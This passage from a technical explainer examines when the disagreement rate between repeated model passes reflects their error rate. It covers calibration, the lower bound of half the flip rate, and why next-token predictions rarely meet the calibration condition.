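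The result can still be useful despite this objection. If a developer has checked the calibration of the votes on labelled questions, and new questions come from the same source, a change in the disagreement rate is reasonable evidence of a change in the error rate. But the theorem cannot establish that the new questions are similar enough to the labelled ones.

### From a dataset's flip rate to a single token

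For repeated passes, the theorem applies to the flip rate between two independent passes, not the rate against the mean prediction or a noise-free run. This flip rate estimates the average error of individual passes. The mean prediction can be more accurate than the average pass. Similarly, the majority in the calibrated example is wrong on 10% of questions, while the average member is wrong on 18%.

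Stronger noise usually raises the flip rate, even if it hardly changes the model's error rate, so the two rates may match at only one noise setting. A developer could find that setting with labelled data, but the match would then result from tuning.

Ordinary text rarely meets the calibration condition because several next tokens may be acceptable. Suppose "a" follows "Vänern is" 60% of the time and "the" 40%, and every pass gives exactly these probabilities. Although the probabilities are calibrated, the votes are not, because every pass has "a" as its top token. The flip rate is therefore zero, even though the next token in the actual text is "the" 40% of the time.

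The gap was large in Ruffenach's story models. Their flip rates never exceeded 33%, while the best model's top token differed from the story's next token about 76% of the time. He may have measured flips against a fixed reference, but even doubling the highest rate to allow for that would give at most 66%, still below the error rate.

Even without calibration, the flip rate gives a lower limit on the error rate if only one answer counts as right. When two passes disagree, at least one must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For example, a flip rate of 12% between passes implies an average error rate of at least 6%. The flip rate gives no useful upper limit, because the passes may also agree on wrong answers.

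Calibration describes an average over many cases, so the equality does not apply to a single token. In the example with a 90% to 10% split, either 10% or 90% of the members are wrong on each question, never 18%, and the votes are the same in both cases. A flip rate of zero at one token is even less informative about the error there, since the passes are either all right or all wrong.
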